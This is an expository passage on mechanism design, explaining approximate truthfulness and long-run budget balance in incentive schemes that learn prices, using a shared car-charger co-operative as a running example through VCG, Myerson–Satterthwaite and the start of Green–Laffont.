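# Approximate Truthfulness and Long-Run Budget Balance in Mechanisms That Learn

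## Learned incentive controllers and the two guarantees asked of them

Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested behaviour produces a chosen result, such as giving a scarce good to whoever values it most. Game theory usually takes the rules as fixed and asks how participants will behave under them. Auctions, road tolls and carbon taxes are all examples of mechanisms. In the classical theory the designer fixes the rules once, but many operators of platforms and infrastructure now repeatedly reset prices, taxes or subsidies using data on how participants have responded. An *incentive controller* is a mechanism whose operator updates payments in this way. Its payment rule can be anything from a single posted price to a neural network.

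Participants in such a scheme should have little to gain from lying, and payments in and out should roughly cancel over the long run, so that the scheme needs no outside money and accumulates no surplus. Theorists have known for decades how to remove the gain from lying when a surplus is allowed, but learning makes even this harder.

### One charger, three users

Suppose a housing co-operative owns one fast charger for electric cars and lets one member use it each hour. Each member has a value for the coming hour, which is the most she would pay for it, and only she knows that value. Members each send the co-operative a number, and it picks a winner and collects payments. Over the weeks, it adjusts its prices based on these numbers.

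A member's private information, in this case her value, is her *type*. Her *utility* is the value of what she gets minus what she pays. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns reports or actions into an outcome and payments. It is *truthful*, or incentive compatible, if no agent can gain by misreporting its type, and *individually rational* if no agent is worse off for taking part. It is *efficient* if it picks the outcome with the largest total value to the agents, which for a single slot means giving the slot to the member who values it most.

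The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, has all of these properties in the charging example. It chooses the efficient outcome according to the reports and charges each agent the loss its presence causes the others. If Ana, Ben and Chloe value the hour at 8, 5 and 3 euros, Ana gets the slot. Without her, Ben would have had it and gained 5 euros of value, so she pays 5. Ben and Chloe pay nothing because their presence causes the others no loss. Ana's utility is therefore 3, and Ben's and Chloe's are 0.

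None of the three can gain by lying. Ana's report determines whether she wins but not what she pays. She gets the slot for 5 if she reports anything above 5, and she ends up with 0 instead of 3 if she reports anything below it. Ben can win only by reporting more than 8, and then he pays 8 for something worth 5 to him. Chloe would lose 5 by doing the same. If winners paid their own reports instead, Ana would do best to report slightly more than 5.

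This argument covers a single hour. Suppose the co-operative also learns, setting tomorrow's minimum price at three-quarters of today's highest report. If Ana honestly reports 8 today, the minimum rises to 6 and she pays 6 tomorrow. If she reports 6 instead, she still wins today at 5, and tomorrow's minimum is 4.50. That is below Ben's report of 5, so she pays 5 again. Lying therefore saves her a euro tomorrow without raising her price today. VCG is truthful within each hour, but adding this learned minimum price gives Ana a reason to lie when she takes both hours into account.

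### Why an operator learns at all

VCG runs on reports alone, but the co-operative in the charging example needs learning to manage the money it collects. At 5 euros an hour, it would take 43,800 euros a year from its own members if their values never changed. To plan refunds in advance, or to set a minimum price that just recovers the cost of the charger, it has to know roughly what members tend to be willing to pay. This means it needs the distribution of types, which a new operator does not have.

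In other settings, the planner cannot rely on agents' reports. Ratliff and Fiez (2018), in *Adaptive Incentive Design*, note that people may not report their preferences truthfully, for reasons of privacy or trust. The classical remedy is to derive a mechanism, usually a static one, from a prior probability distribution over types, but this helps only if the planner has a useful prior. Agents may also be unable to report their preferences because, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, some do not fully know their own objectives. Often the authority does not ask for reports at all. In the opening examples of *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), electricity consumers decide when to use power and drivers choose their routes, and the authority can influence them only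 through prices, subsidies, tolls and taxes. It then has to infer their preferences from their behavior.

A mechanism incurs losses while it learns, because its early payments are based on poor estimates. These losses are usually measured by *regret*, the mechanism's total shortfall against a stated benchmark over T rounds. A common benchmark is an operator who knew every type from the start. Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average per round goes to zero. If the co-operative's regret is 10 times the square root of T, its total loss keeps growing, from 100 after 100 hours to 1,000 after 10,000 hours, but its average loss falls from 1 to 0.10 an hour.

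### The loop of adaptive incentive design

In a variant of the example, Ana has the charger to herself and chooses how much energy x to draw in the hour. She would draw 7 units if power were free, and any other amount costs her (x − 7)²/2 in inconvenience. The co-operative wants her to draw 4, to limit the load on the building's cable. At a price p per unit, she minimises (x − 7)²/2 + px, which gives x = 7 − p. The co-operative knows the form of her inconvenience cost but not the number 7. It posts a price of 1, sees her draw 6, and infers that she would draw 7 if power were free. It then raises the price to 3, and she draws 4.

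Ratliff and Fiez built the general version of this loop for several agents whose costs depend on one another. They write each agent's cost as a weighted sum of known functions, where the unknown weights are the agent's type. In their main case the agents play a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by deviating alone. At equilibrium, each agent's marginal cost and marginal payment cancel out. Because the planner set the payment and can compute its marginal effect, every observed response yields one linear equation per agent in the unknown weights. The planner adjusts the estimated weights to shrink the squared prediction error, solves for payments that would make the target an equilibrium if the estimates were right, issues them, and observes again. They describe the aim as "asymptotic or approximate incentive compatibility", by which they mean that responses converge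 to the planner's target. This convergence does not bound what an agent could gain by misrepresenting its type.

Without noise, the estimates converge to the true weights exponentially fast, provided the responses keep varying enough to reveal every weight. Control engineers call this condition *persistent excitation*, but a planner who has reached the target has no reason to keep disturbing it to produce that variation. In one simulation with two players, the estimate for one player appeared not to converge, probably because the responses had stopped varying enough. In another, which modeled price competition between two firms, prices reached the target almost at once, while the parameter estimates took far longer to converge. This suggests that a planner can steer agents to the target while its estimates of their preferences are still poor.

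Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang's *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) manages the trade-off between gathering information and using it. The planner keeps a running measure of the information gathered so far. When that measure is below a slowly rising threshold, the planner issues random payments and updates its estimates; otherwise it issues the payments that look best on current estimates. Regret, defined as the summed squared distance between actual and desired actions, provably grows no faster than t^(2/3) log t after t rounds. In this model, each agent's cost depends only on its own action. Vasileiou and colleagues then extended the method to agents whose costs depend on each other, with a bound of order t^(1/2) log t on the sum of squared gaps in social cost.

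The second bound counts squared errors, and squaring makes small errors smaller, so it isn't necessarily an improvement on the first. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of squares of that order caps the unsquared total only at order t^(3/4) times the square root of log t, which is still sublinear. The guarantee also depends on the planner having the right family of cost functions. When Vasileiou and colleagues simulated agents whose costs lay outside the assumed family, the error in the payments settled above zero.

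An operator can set payments without estimating agents' types. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the operator gradually moves each agent's payment rate towards that agent's externality, which is the marginal cost of its action to society minus the marginal cost to itself. VCG applies the same idea to a whole outcome at once. If the process settles, the resulting equilibrium is socially optimal, and the operator does not need to know the rule by which agents adjust their behaviour. Payments must change more slowly than behaviour, which Maheshwari and colleagues count as an advantage because frequent changes often hinder participation. However, the operator must be able to find out each agent's marginal cost at its current action. This is reasonable on a road network, where delay depends on traffic the operator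 can observe, but finding out Ana's inconvenience is most of the problem the mechanism has to solve.

### Reports, actions and patience

An agent can mislead a controller that learns from reports by submitting false numbers. If the controller learns from actions instead, the agent has to behave as if it had another type. This usually hurts the agent more, because it bears the consequences of that behaviour.

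Ana can still gain by misrepresenting her demand. If she draws 4 units instead of 6 at the opening price of 1, her cost for the hour, inconvenience plus payment, rises from 6.50 to 8.50. The co-operative then infers that she would draw 5 if power were free, and concludes that a price of 1 is enough to bring her to 4. In the next hour she draws the 6 she wants at that price, at a cost of 6.50. If she had honestly drawn 6 in the first hour, the price in the second would have been 3 and her cost 16.50. The deception adds 2 to her cost in the first hour and saves her 10 in the second.

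Whether Ana does this depends on how much weight she gives the next hour. *Myopic* agents count only the present round, so a myopic Ana honestly draws 6. *Patient* agents count all rounds equally, and a patient Ana lies. *Impatient* agents discount later rounds, and an impatient Ana gains from this lie if she gives the next hour more than a fifth of the weight she gives the present one. Smaller lies benefit her at lower weights, because the loss from a small lie shrinks with the square of its size, while the saving shrinks only in proportion to its size.

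The convergence results above assume that agents do not try to influence future payments. Vasileiou and colleagues state that each agent immediately chooses its best response to the current incentive, and in their follow-up agents play the equilibrium of the current round. Zhang and colleagues divide time into seasons of many steps. Their agents plan ahead within a season but ignore how their behaviour affects the next season's payments. In the scheme of Maheshwari and colleagues, agents may learn in many ways, but the model assumes they adapt to the payments without trying to change them. This seems a fair approximation for one driver among a hundred thousand, since her data barely shift the toll, but it is a poor one for three neighbours who share a charger every evening.

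### What the operator wants guaranteed

*Near-truthfulness* is the guarantee that no agent can gain more than a small amount by misreporting its type or acting as if it had a different one. Definitions differ mainly in whether that limit applies to each round or to the whole horizon. The guarantee matters more to an operator who learns, because a lie that would spoil only one allocation in a one-off auction also enters the controller's data and makes the next prices wrong for honest users. If agents can gain by lying, members with the time and skill to game the charger will also benefit at the expense of those without.

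*Long-run budget balance* is the guarantee that total payments in and total payments out are nearly equal over the whole horizon. Somebody has to fund a persistent deficit, while a persistent surplus is money taken from the users. A co-operative, for example, should not collect 43,800 euros a year from its members for a charger it already owns. It does not need to balance its budget every hour, because it has a bank account and can use a surplus on Tuesday to cover a deficit on Friday.

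When the operator knows the agents' preferences, it can steer their choices and still balance its budget. Instead of charging Ana 3x, the co-operative can charge her 3x − 12. The constant doesn't change her choice, so she still draws 4 units, and she pays nothing. Zhang and colleagues characterise all payments of this form, linear plus a constant, that bring a group of agents to the social optimum with transfers summing to zero. When the operator has to learn the preferences, its errors affect the budget. If the co-operative mistakes Ana's 7 for 7.5, it charges 3.5x − 14, she draws 3.5 units, and it pays her 1.75.

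Zhang and colleagues prove that average regret and average net transfer both go to zero when the planner adds a shrinking random disturbance to the payments to keep learning. The proven rate is slow. With a two-dimensional system state and the disturbance tuned to balance the error terms, the bound on the average imbalance falls roughly as the tenth root of the number of seasons, so cutting it tenfold takes ten billion times as many seasons. The total imbalance may keep growing even as the average shrinks. Actual performance can be better than the bound, and both averages did approach zero in their simulation of three countries sharing pollution. The simulated countries, like the agents in the proof, played each season's equilibrium without considering the next season's payments, so the result does not limit how much a patient country could gain by pretending to have a different preference.

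## What approximate truthfulness means and what it permits

Theorists use ε (epsilon) for the most that an agent can gain by lying, in the same units as her utility. If ε is 10 cents in the charging co-operative, no member can gain more than 10 cents from a false report. This description doesn't specify what the member knows about the others when she chooses her lie, or whether the 10 cents covers one hour or a whole year. The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on both.

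### Limits on the gain from one report

Suppose an agent of type v reports r while the others report w, and write U(r; v, w) for her utility. Her gain from lying is the difference between what her best report earns and what the honest one earns:

G(v, w) = [max over r of U(r; v, w)] − U(v; v, w)

*Approximate Strategyproofness* (Lubin and Parkes, 2012) surveys the guarantees based on this quantity. The table lists the main ones, along with a version for repeated play. E is the average over the other agents' types, assuming those agents are honest, and δ is a small probability.

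| Form of ε-truthfulness | Condition, for every type v |
|---|---|
| For every report of the others | G(v, w) ≤ ε for every w |
| On average over the others' types | E[U(r; v, w)] − E[U(v; v, w)] ≤ ε for every r |
| With high probability | G(v, w) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Asymptotic, over T rounds | The average gain per round from any strategy goes to zero as T grows |

Suppose the co-operative made each winner pay her own report. Ana values the hour at 8 euros, and the highest rival report is either 3 or 7, with equal probability. If she reports 8, she wins and her utility is 0. If she knew the rival report, she would report just above it and gain about 5 euros when it is 3 or about 1 euro when it is 7. A guarantee that holds whatever the others report therefore requires an ε of 5. If she doesn't know the rival report, she does best to report just above 3, which wins half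 the time and earns her about 2.50 euros on average, so the average form requires an ε of only 2.50. An ε of 1 is enough with probability one half, because she can gain at most 1 euro when the rival report is 7.

Schummer (1999), in *Almost-dominant Strategy Implementation*, objects to averages because they can hide a small chance of a very large gain. Using averages also means assuming that agents know no more than the designer expects. If Ana learns that the highest rival report will be 3, she can gain 5 euros, twice what the average form allows.

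The high-probability form suits agents who have partial information about the others' reports. Lubin and Parkes describe payment rules for exchanges that trade bundles of goods, designed to keep 70% or 80% of the possible gains from misreporting small. In computed equilibria of these exchanges, agents' reports stayed close to the truth, although in 2012 no theory explained why.

Many learning mechanisms also make random choices to explore. A mechanism is truthful in expectation if an agent cannot gain on average by lying, and universally truthful if she cannot gain by lying whatever the random draw. As *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026) explains, truthfulness in expectation works only for agents who maximise their average value. Someone who dislikes risk might lie to avoid a gamble that is good for her on average. Universal truthfulness does not depend on her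 attitude to risk.

The size of ε means little without a scale. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) studies mechanisms without money, where utilities run from 0 to 1 by convention and ε is a share of the largest possible gain. Multiplying an agent's utility by ten also multiplies her gain from lying by ten, so if utilities had no upper limit, only an exactly truthful mechanism could satisfy a fixed ε. In mechanisms with money, ε is an amount in euros, but it must still be compared with the sums at stake.

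### Gains that build up over many rounds

Even when a mechanism limits what a participant can gain by lying in a single round, she may gain much more by lying over many rounds. Under the learned minimum price described earlier, ε per round is zero. But if Ana truthfully reports 8 every hour, she pays 5 euros in the first hour and 6 in each later one. If she always reports 6 instead, she pays 5 euros every hour. Lying therefore gains her T − 1 euros over T hours, and her average gain approaches 1 euro an hour as T grows.

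If today's reports had no effect on later rounds, limiting the gain from misreporting to ε per round would limit the total gain over T rounds to εT. This limit need not hold in a learning mechanism, because a misreport that gains an agent nothing today can change every later price.

Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback*, therefore define truthfulness over the whole horizon. Their agents, such as customers of a cloud-computing service, find out what an allocation is worth to them only by using it, and report their experience after each round. An agent might accept losses in early rounds to gain in later ones, so the definition compares honest reporting with every possible strategy π, including strategies that react to past prices and allocations. If U_T is her total utility over T rounds when she is honest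 and U_T(π) is her total under π, the mechanism is asymptotically truthful when

E[U_T(π) − U_T] grows more slowly than T, for every π,

whatever the other agents do. Here E averages over the randomness in the agents' experiences. In a weaker version, this has to hold only when the others are honest.

In the mechanism that Kandasamy and colleagues propose, an agent's total gain from lying over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. If it were exactly T^(2/3) euros, she could gain 100 euros over 1,000 rounds and 10,000 euros over a million. An agent who plans to stay for a million rounds therefore has more reason to work out a lie than one who stays for a thousand, even though the guarantee looks ten times stronger per round, with the average gain falling from 10 cents to 1 cent.

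For impatient agents, it also matters when the gain is measured. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, use a repeated prisoners' dilemma in which each player earns 2 per round while both cooperate. A player who defects in the last round earns 3, a gain of 1. If players value each round 1% less than the one before and the last round comes after 500 others, that gain is worth less than 0.01 at the start of play. Cooperating throughout therefore satisfies a limit of ε = 0.01 if the gain is measured at the start, but in the last round the player can still gain 1. The two measures are the same only if players don't discount later rounds. An operator who wants honest reports in every round therefore has to limit the gain measured at the time of each report.

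### A small gain can conceal a larger lie

An operator who learns from reports also needs to know how far those reports can be from the truth, and ε does not measure this directly. Suppose Ana values each unit of energy at v euros, and the co-operative asks for v and supplies as many units as she reports. If she reports r, she receives r units and pays (1 + d)r²/2, so her utility is

v·r − (1 + d)r²/2.

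When d is zero, this is largest at r = v, and she reports honestly. Now suppose the co-operative has misjudged its payment rule and d is positive. Her best report is v/(1 + d). It earns her v²/(2(1 + d)), while honesty earns (1 − d)v²/2, so lying gains her

d²v²/(2(1 + d)).

If d is 0.1, she under-reports by about 9% and gains about 0.0045v². With v equal to 8, she reports 7.27 and raises her utility by only 1%, from 28.80 to 29.09 euros.

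Ana's utility is nearly flat around its peak, so the gain is proportional to the square of the lie. It equals (1 + d)/2 times that square, so a gain of order ε allows a lie of order √ε. To bring the lie down from 9% to 1%, the co-operative must cut the gain about ninetyfold, to a third of a cent when v is 8.

A similar quadratic relationship appears in the bottleneck model, a standard account of rush-hour queues. In *Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model* (2026), travellers report their preferred time only to the nearest slot. The gain from misreporting by one slot is at most a constant times the square of the slot's width, so halving the width cuts this upper bound to a quarter.

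The lie can be far larger than √ε if utility does not curve in this way. *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balseiro, Besbes and Castro, 2021) analyses a pricing rule that some online advertising platforms have used. If the charger used this rule with a lower floor of 5 euros and an upper floor of 5.10, a member who reports less than 5 would get nothing, one who reports between the floors would pay her report, and one who reports more would pay 5.10. Nobody could gain more than 10 cents by lying, but everyone whose value is above 5 would do best to report exactly 5. For example, Ana, whose value is 8, would understate it by 3 euros to save 10 cents.

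Lies like these bias the operator's data. Random errors shrink as reports accumulate, but if every member under-reports by 9%, the estimated average value will still be 9% too low after ten thousand hours. The co-operative could scale the reports back up if it knew that everyone was lying optimally. But it can't infer who is lying from a limit on the gain, and a report of 7.27 could come from an honest member with that value or from Ana.

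A controller that learns from actions has the same difficulty even if nobody means to deceive it. In the earlier example, Ana would draw 7 units if power were free, and at a price of 1 she minimises her cost by drawing 6. Drawing 5.8 or 6.2 costs her 2 cents more. If she ignores a difference that small, the co-operative's estimate of her free-power demand can be anywhere from 6.8 to 7.2.

The damage to the outcome can also be larger than ε. *Segmentation, Incentives and Privacy* (2018) considers a mechanism that chooses outcomes at random, favouring those with higher total value. If every consumer misreports by at most β, the loss in total value is at most a constant multiple of β plus a term that vanishes as the number of consumers grows. When β is of order √ε, so is this bound, apart from the vanishing term, and √ε is much larger than ε when ε is small.

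Some learning mechanisms are therefore designed to limit lying. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (2025) presents a mechanism that occasionally and unpredictably runs a round in which a false report cannot help the agent and may leave her worse off. It proves that the mechanism has an equilibrium in which large misreports are rare.

### What slack buys the designer

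Under exact truthfulness, the rule for who gets the good determines each agent's payment, up to a constant. Allowing agents a small gain from lying gives the designer more freedom over payments. Balseiro and colleagues measure how much extra revenue a seller can earn with that freedom when she sells one item to one buyer. She knows the distribution of his value but not the value itself. Under exact truthfulness, posting a single price maximizes her revenue.

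A rounding argument usually attributed to Noam Nisan limits the extra revenue to order √ε. Take any ε-truthful mechanism for one buyer, and measure money so that the highest possible value is 1. List every combination of allocation and payment that the mechanism can produce, reduce each payment by a fraction √ε, and let the buyer choose from the list. He now has no reason to lie, because he picks the entry he likes best. He may switch to a cheaper entry than the one meant for him, but if its original payment is lower by k, he loses k√ε of the discount. Before the discount, switching could gain him at most ε, so he switches only if k√ε is at most ε, which means k is at most √ε.

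The seller thus loses at most √ε from the switch and a further fraction √ε from the discount. *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization* (2018) shows that the new mechanism earns at least (1 − √ε)(Rev − √ε), where Rev is the old mechanism's revenue. Since the new mechanism is exactly truthful, no ε-truthful mechanism can beat the best posted price by more than order √ε.

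Balseiro and colleagues show that the revenue gain is usually smaller than this and depends on how quickly revenue falls as the posted price p moves away from the best price p*. If the loss near p* is proportional to |p − p*|^α, with α greater than 1, the gain is of order ε^(α/(2α − 1)), up to a logarithmic factor. For a smooth revenue curve, α is 2 and the gain is of order ε^(2/3). The gain approaches order √ε as the curve becomes very flat around its peak, and order ε as the peak becomes a sharp corner. Ignoring constants, when ε is 0.001 the gain is about 0.01 for a smooth curve, 0.03 for a very flat one and 0.001 for a sharp corner.

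The seller has to randomise to gain more than order ε. Her probability of selling rises gradually with the reported value around p*, instead of jumping from 0 to 1. The two-floor rule, with floors ε apart, is the best mechanism that doesn't randomise. It earns extra revenue because buyers who could have paid the lower floor pay up to ε more.

The extra revenue comes entirely from buyers who forgo a gain of up to ε. Balseiro and colleagues assume that a buyer with several nearly optimal reports chooses the one that is best for the seller. If buyers take the full gain, everyone whose value is above the lower floor reports that floor, and the seller earns no more than from a posted price. An operator who relied on this revenue to cover a cost would then run a deficit.

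In the seller's problem, the benefit of slack disappears as ε goes to zero, but this is not true of every design problem. Schummer studies rules for dividing two goods between two people. If the rule must be efficient and exactly truthful, one person always gets everything. If lying may bring a gain worth at most a small amount of the first good, Schummer finds efficient rules that still give nearly all of that good to one person but can divide the second in widely varying ways. This flexibility remains however small the permitted gain, so sharing the second good efficiently is impossible only when the rule must be exactly truthful.

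### Truthfulness in large markets

A mechanism that is easy to exploit in a small group may be nearly truthful in a large one, because one report among thousands hardly moves the price. Azevedo and Budish (2019) define this property in *Strategy-proofness in the Large* using the average form of ε-truthfulness. They assume that the other agents' reports are drawn independently from the same distribution, which gives every possible report some chance of appearing. For any such distribution and any ε, there must be a market size beyond which no agent expects to gain more than ε by lying.

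Suppose the co-operative grows to 1,000 members with 500 identical slots, and everyone who gets a slot pays the lowest winning report. Each member values a slot at either 8 or 2 euros, with equal probability. If exactly 500 members value a slot at 8, they all pay 8. Any one of them could report just above 2 and still win, lowering the price to about 2 and saving nearly 6 euros. But a member who values a slot at 8 gains from this only if exactly 499 of the other 999 do too, which has a probability of about 2.5%. Otherwise the false report doesn't change her utility, so her average gain is about 15 cents. With 100,000 members and 50,000 slots, it would be about 1.5 cents.

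A guarantee that holds whatever the others report would still need an ε of about 6 euros in both cases, because the unlucky split remains possible in a market of any size. For the average form, the gain falls with the square root of the number of participants.

*Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (2026) finds the same rate in an electricity market. A consumer profits from under-reporting her demand only if doing so changes the price set the day before delivery. That requires total demand to be close to a point where the supply curve steps up, and the probability of this shrinks with the square root of the number of consumers. Reducing the expected gain tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many consumers.

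Azevedo and Budish show that a mechanism is truthful in large markets if it treats agents alike and no agent prefers what another agent receives. In a large market, an agent who imitates another type gets roughly what agents of that type already get, which she does not prefer to her own outcome. Lubin and Parkes list uniform-price auctions, in which all winners pay the same price, among the mechanisms that pass this test. Auctions in which winners pay their own bids fail it, because a bidder can reduce her own payment however many others take part.

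A nearly truthful mechanism in a large market may leave agents no better off for taking part. Basu (2023), in *Optimal Mechanism Design with Approximate Incentive Compatibility and Many Players*, considers agents who each have private evidence about an unknown fact. The mechanism chooses the best option according to their pooled evidence and charges each agent exactly what that option is worth to her on average, so the designer takes the entire benefit. With on the order of 1/ε² agents, one report hardly affects the choice or the payment, so nobody can gain more than ε by lying.

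### Whether agents ignore small gains

A limit on the gain from lying produces honest reports only if agents pass up gains below that limit. Schummer makes this assumption explicit and gives three reasons for it. Finding a profitable lie may require costly information about the other agents, working it out may take effort, and some people value honesty enough to give up a small gain for it. Kandasamy and colleagues add that the assumption is especially reasonable when agents don't know their own values. Lubin and Parkes formalize the idea with a cost of manipulation, C, and count a mechanism as truthful enough if no agent can gain more than C by lying.

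In repeated play, an agent can work out a lie once and use it many times. In the example with d equal to 0.1, Ana gains 29 cents each time she under-reports. If working out the lie takes an evening that she values at 50 euros, it isn't worth doing for one hour, but her gains cover the 50 euros after about 172 hours. Software reduces the effort further, since one member can write a program that all the others copy. If hundreds of members use the same program, their reports are no longer independent, and the large-market argument doesn't apply to them.

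An agent also does not have to calculate the best lie. When agents are likely to make small adjustments and watch the results, Lubin and Parkes recommend looking at *marginal incentives*, the rate at which utility rises as a report first moves away from the truth. In Ana's case this rate is d times v, or 0.80 euros for each unit by which she lowers her report. A program that keeps lowering the report slightly as long as utility rises would find the 9% lie without knowing the payment rule. Repetition also makes agents' ignorance of others' reports a weaker protection against lying, because past prices and allocations contain information about those reports.

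The premise is therefore more plausible for someone who uses a mechanism occasionally than for a program that uses it every hour. If Ana's evening is worth 50 euros and she uses the charger every hour for a year, lying isn't worth the effort only if it gains her less than about 0.6 cents an hour. With v equal to 8, that limit still allows a lie of about 1.3%. This assumes that the payment rule stays fixed, and Ana may gain more if she can also influence what the co-operative learns.

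## Forms of budget balance and their conflict with truthfulness

Like ε-truthfulness, budget balance has several definitions, and some of them allow a deficit that never stops growing. Let B_t be the operator's surplus in round t, meaning the money it takes in minus the money it pays out, so that a negative B_t is a deficit.

### From exact balance to a vanishing average

Most of the forms in the table come from research on learning prices, which *Better Regret Rates in Bilateral Trade via Sublinear Budget Violation* (Lunghi, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2025) describes. Zhang and colleagues use the last form for their scheme with seasons.

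| Form of balance | Condition |
|---|---|
| Strong | B_t = 0 in every round |
| Weak | B_t ≥ 0 in every round |
| In expectation | B_t averages zero over the agents' possible types |
| Global | B_1 + … + B_T ≥ 0 |
| Global with a permitted violation | B_1 + … + B_T ≥ −V_T, where V_T grows more slowly than T |
| Vanishing average net imbalance | (B_1 + … + B_T)/T goes to zero as T grows |

Strong balance implies all the others. Weak balance implies global balance, and global balance implies the version with a permitted violation. However, neither weak nor global balance guarantees that the average net imbalance vanishes, because both allow a surplus of any size. The co-operative would satisfy both even if it kept the 43,800 euros a year that VCG collects from its members.

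The permitted violation and the vanishing average both allow a total deficit that grows without bound. Lunghi and colleagues consider this acceptable because the subsidy per round becomes negligible. That is reasonable for an operator whose income grows with the number of rounds. But if the deficit after T hourly rounds is T^(3/4) euros, a co-operative with a fixed reserve of 5,000 euros would run out of money after about 85,500 rounds, or just under ten years.

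Global balance avoids this by requiring that the final total isn't negative, but it doesn't limit the deficit before the end. An operator with little credit may therefore also need to limit how far its account can fall.

Balance in expectation requires payments to balance on average. Wang (2022) defines a one-sided version, in which the mechanism must not lose money in expectation. Even if every round balances exactly in expectation, the operator may well end the horizon in deficit, which global balance forbids. When rounds are independent, surpluses and deficits largely cancel, so the average imbalance per round vanishes as the number of rounds T grows, but the typical total imbalance still grows with the square root of T.

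### A trade that costs as much as it creates

Suppose the co-operative assigns charging hours in advance and lets members resell them. Ana holds the coming hour, and Ben would like to buy it. The hour is worth s to Ana and b to Ben. These values are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 euro. Efficiency requires a trade whenever b is greater than s. The gain from trade is then b − s, which averages 1/6 euro, or about 17 cents, counting hours without a trade as zero.

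When there is a trade, VCG charges Ben s and pays Ana b. Ben pays the lowest amount he could have reported and still won the hour, and Ana receives the highest amount she could have reported and still sold it, so neither can get a better price by lying. If s is 30 cents and b is 80, Ben pays 30 cents, Ana receives 80, and the co-operative has to cover the other 50. Its deficit always equals b − s, the value the trade creates, so it also averages 1/6 euro.

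The co-operative could instead post a fixed price of 50 cents and let the two trade if both agree. Ben would pay Ana directly, so the budget would balance. They would trade only when s is below 1/2 and b is above it, which happens a quarter of the time. The gain from those trades averages 1/2 euro, so the overall average is 1/8 euro, or 12.5 cents. No other fixed price does better, since a price of p yields an average gain of p(1 − p)/2. The co-operative loses a quarter of the possible gain because it misses trades such as one between a seller at 30 cents and a buyer at 45.

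### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A different payment rule might seem able to make all the worthwhile trades without a subsidy. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can under the following premises:

- Each trader knows only their own value. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in some interval.
- The two intervals overlap. If Ana's value never exceeded 40 cents and Ben's never fell below 60, a price of 50 would always work.
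- Participation is voluntary. Once a trader knows their own value, they must not expect to lose by taking part.
- The outcome is efficient, so the two trade whenever b is greater than s.
- Nobody outside the trade contributes money.

The theorem requires only that honesty be best on average when the other trader is honest too. Even this weaker form of truthfulness is incompatible with the premises, so the stronger form that VCG satisfies is as well. The theorem also covers haggling and any other bargaining game, because any equilibrium of such a game can be turned into a truthful mechanism with the same results. A mediator asks both traders for their values and then makes the moves they would have made in that equilibrium.

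The proof calculates how much utility each trader must get. Let Q(b) be the probability that Ben gets the hour when his value is b. If his value were higher by a small h, he could still report b, and he would gain an extra h whenever he got the hour. Comparing this lie with its reverse shows that his expected utility must rise with his value at the rate Q(b).

Efficiency requires that Ben get the hour whenever s is below b, so Q(b) = b. Adding up the increases shows that he must expect b²/2 more than he would with a value of 0, which averages 1/6 over his possible values. By the same reasoning, Ana must expect on average 1/6 more than she would with a value of 1. Even if those two extreme types get nothing, the traders need 1/3 between them, but their trades create only 1/6. Without a subsidy, the extreme types must together lose 1/6, so at least one of them would refuse to take part. The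 argument does not depend on the details of the payment rule, so a better rule cannot help.

For other distributions, the smallest average subsidy is

∫ F_s(t)(1 − F_b(t)) dt,

taken from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest. Here F_s(t) is the probability that the seller's value is at most t, and 1 − F_b(t) is the probability that the buyer's value is above t. When both values have the same range, this subsidy equals the entire expected gain from trade. Varying the subsidy with the reports doesn't reduce its average. If a new seller and buyer arrive every hour, with values as in the example, an efficient mechanism therefore loses T/6 euros on average over T hours. This violates every form of balance in the table, including those that tolerate a growing deficit.

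Exact efficiency can also require a much larger subsidy than near-efficiency. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal probability. A price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade, so the theorem fails when values cannot fall between these extremes. If each value instead has a 1% chance of falling between its two extremes, with all points equally likely, the theorem applies again and the formula gives a minimum subsidy of about 0.50 euros. A price of 2 still needs no subsidy and loses only about 0.002 euros of the average gain.

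In the uniform example, the sacrifice is larger. The best balanced mechanism trades only when Ben's value exceeds Ana's by at least 25 cents, and its average gain is 9/64 euro, about 84% of the maximum. Ana and Ben can achieve this by each naming a price and trading at the midpoint if Ben's is higher. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite cite, Ana asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and Ben offers 2b/3 + 1/12. Both misstate their values, but if a mediator applied these formulas for them, honesty would be optimal on average.

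A broker who controls the trade and wants to maximise profit allows it only when the gap is at least 50 cents. The table compares the results for the uniform example.

| Mechanism | Average gain from trade (euros) | Operator's average balance (euros) | When honesty is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.167 | −0.167 | Whatever the other reports |
| Best balanced mechanism | 0.141 | 0 | On average, if the other is honest |
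| Fixed price of 1/2 | 0.125 | 0 | Whatever the other reports |
| Profit-maximising broker | 0.083 | +0.042 | Whatever the other reports |

The broker never runs a deficit and so satisfies weak balance, but keeps half of the gain that remains and prevents many worthwhile trades.

### The Green–Laffont result

When the co-operative auctions its own hours, VCG produces a surplus, but refunding it can give bidders a reason to misreport. Suppose the co-operative splits Ana's 5-euro payment equally among Ana, Ben and Chloe. Ben's report sets Ana's price, so he can increase his refund by exaggerating. If he reports 7.99 euros instead of 5, Ana still wins, and his refund rises from 1.67 to 2.66 euros.

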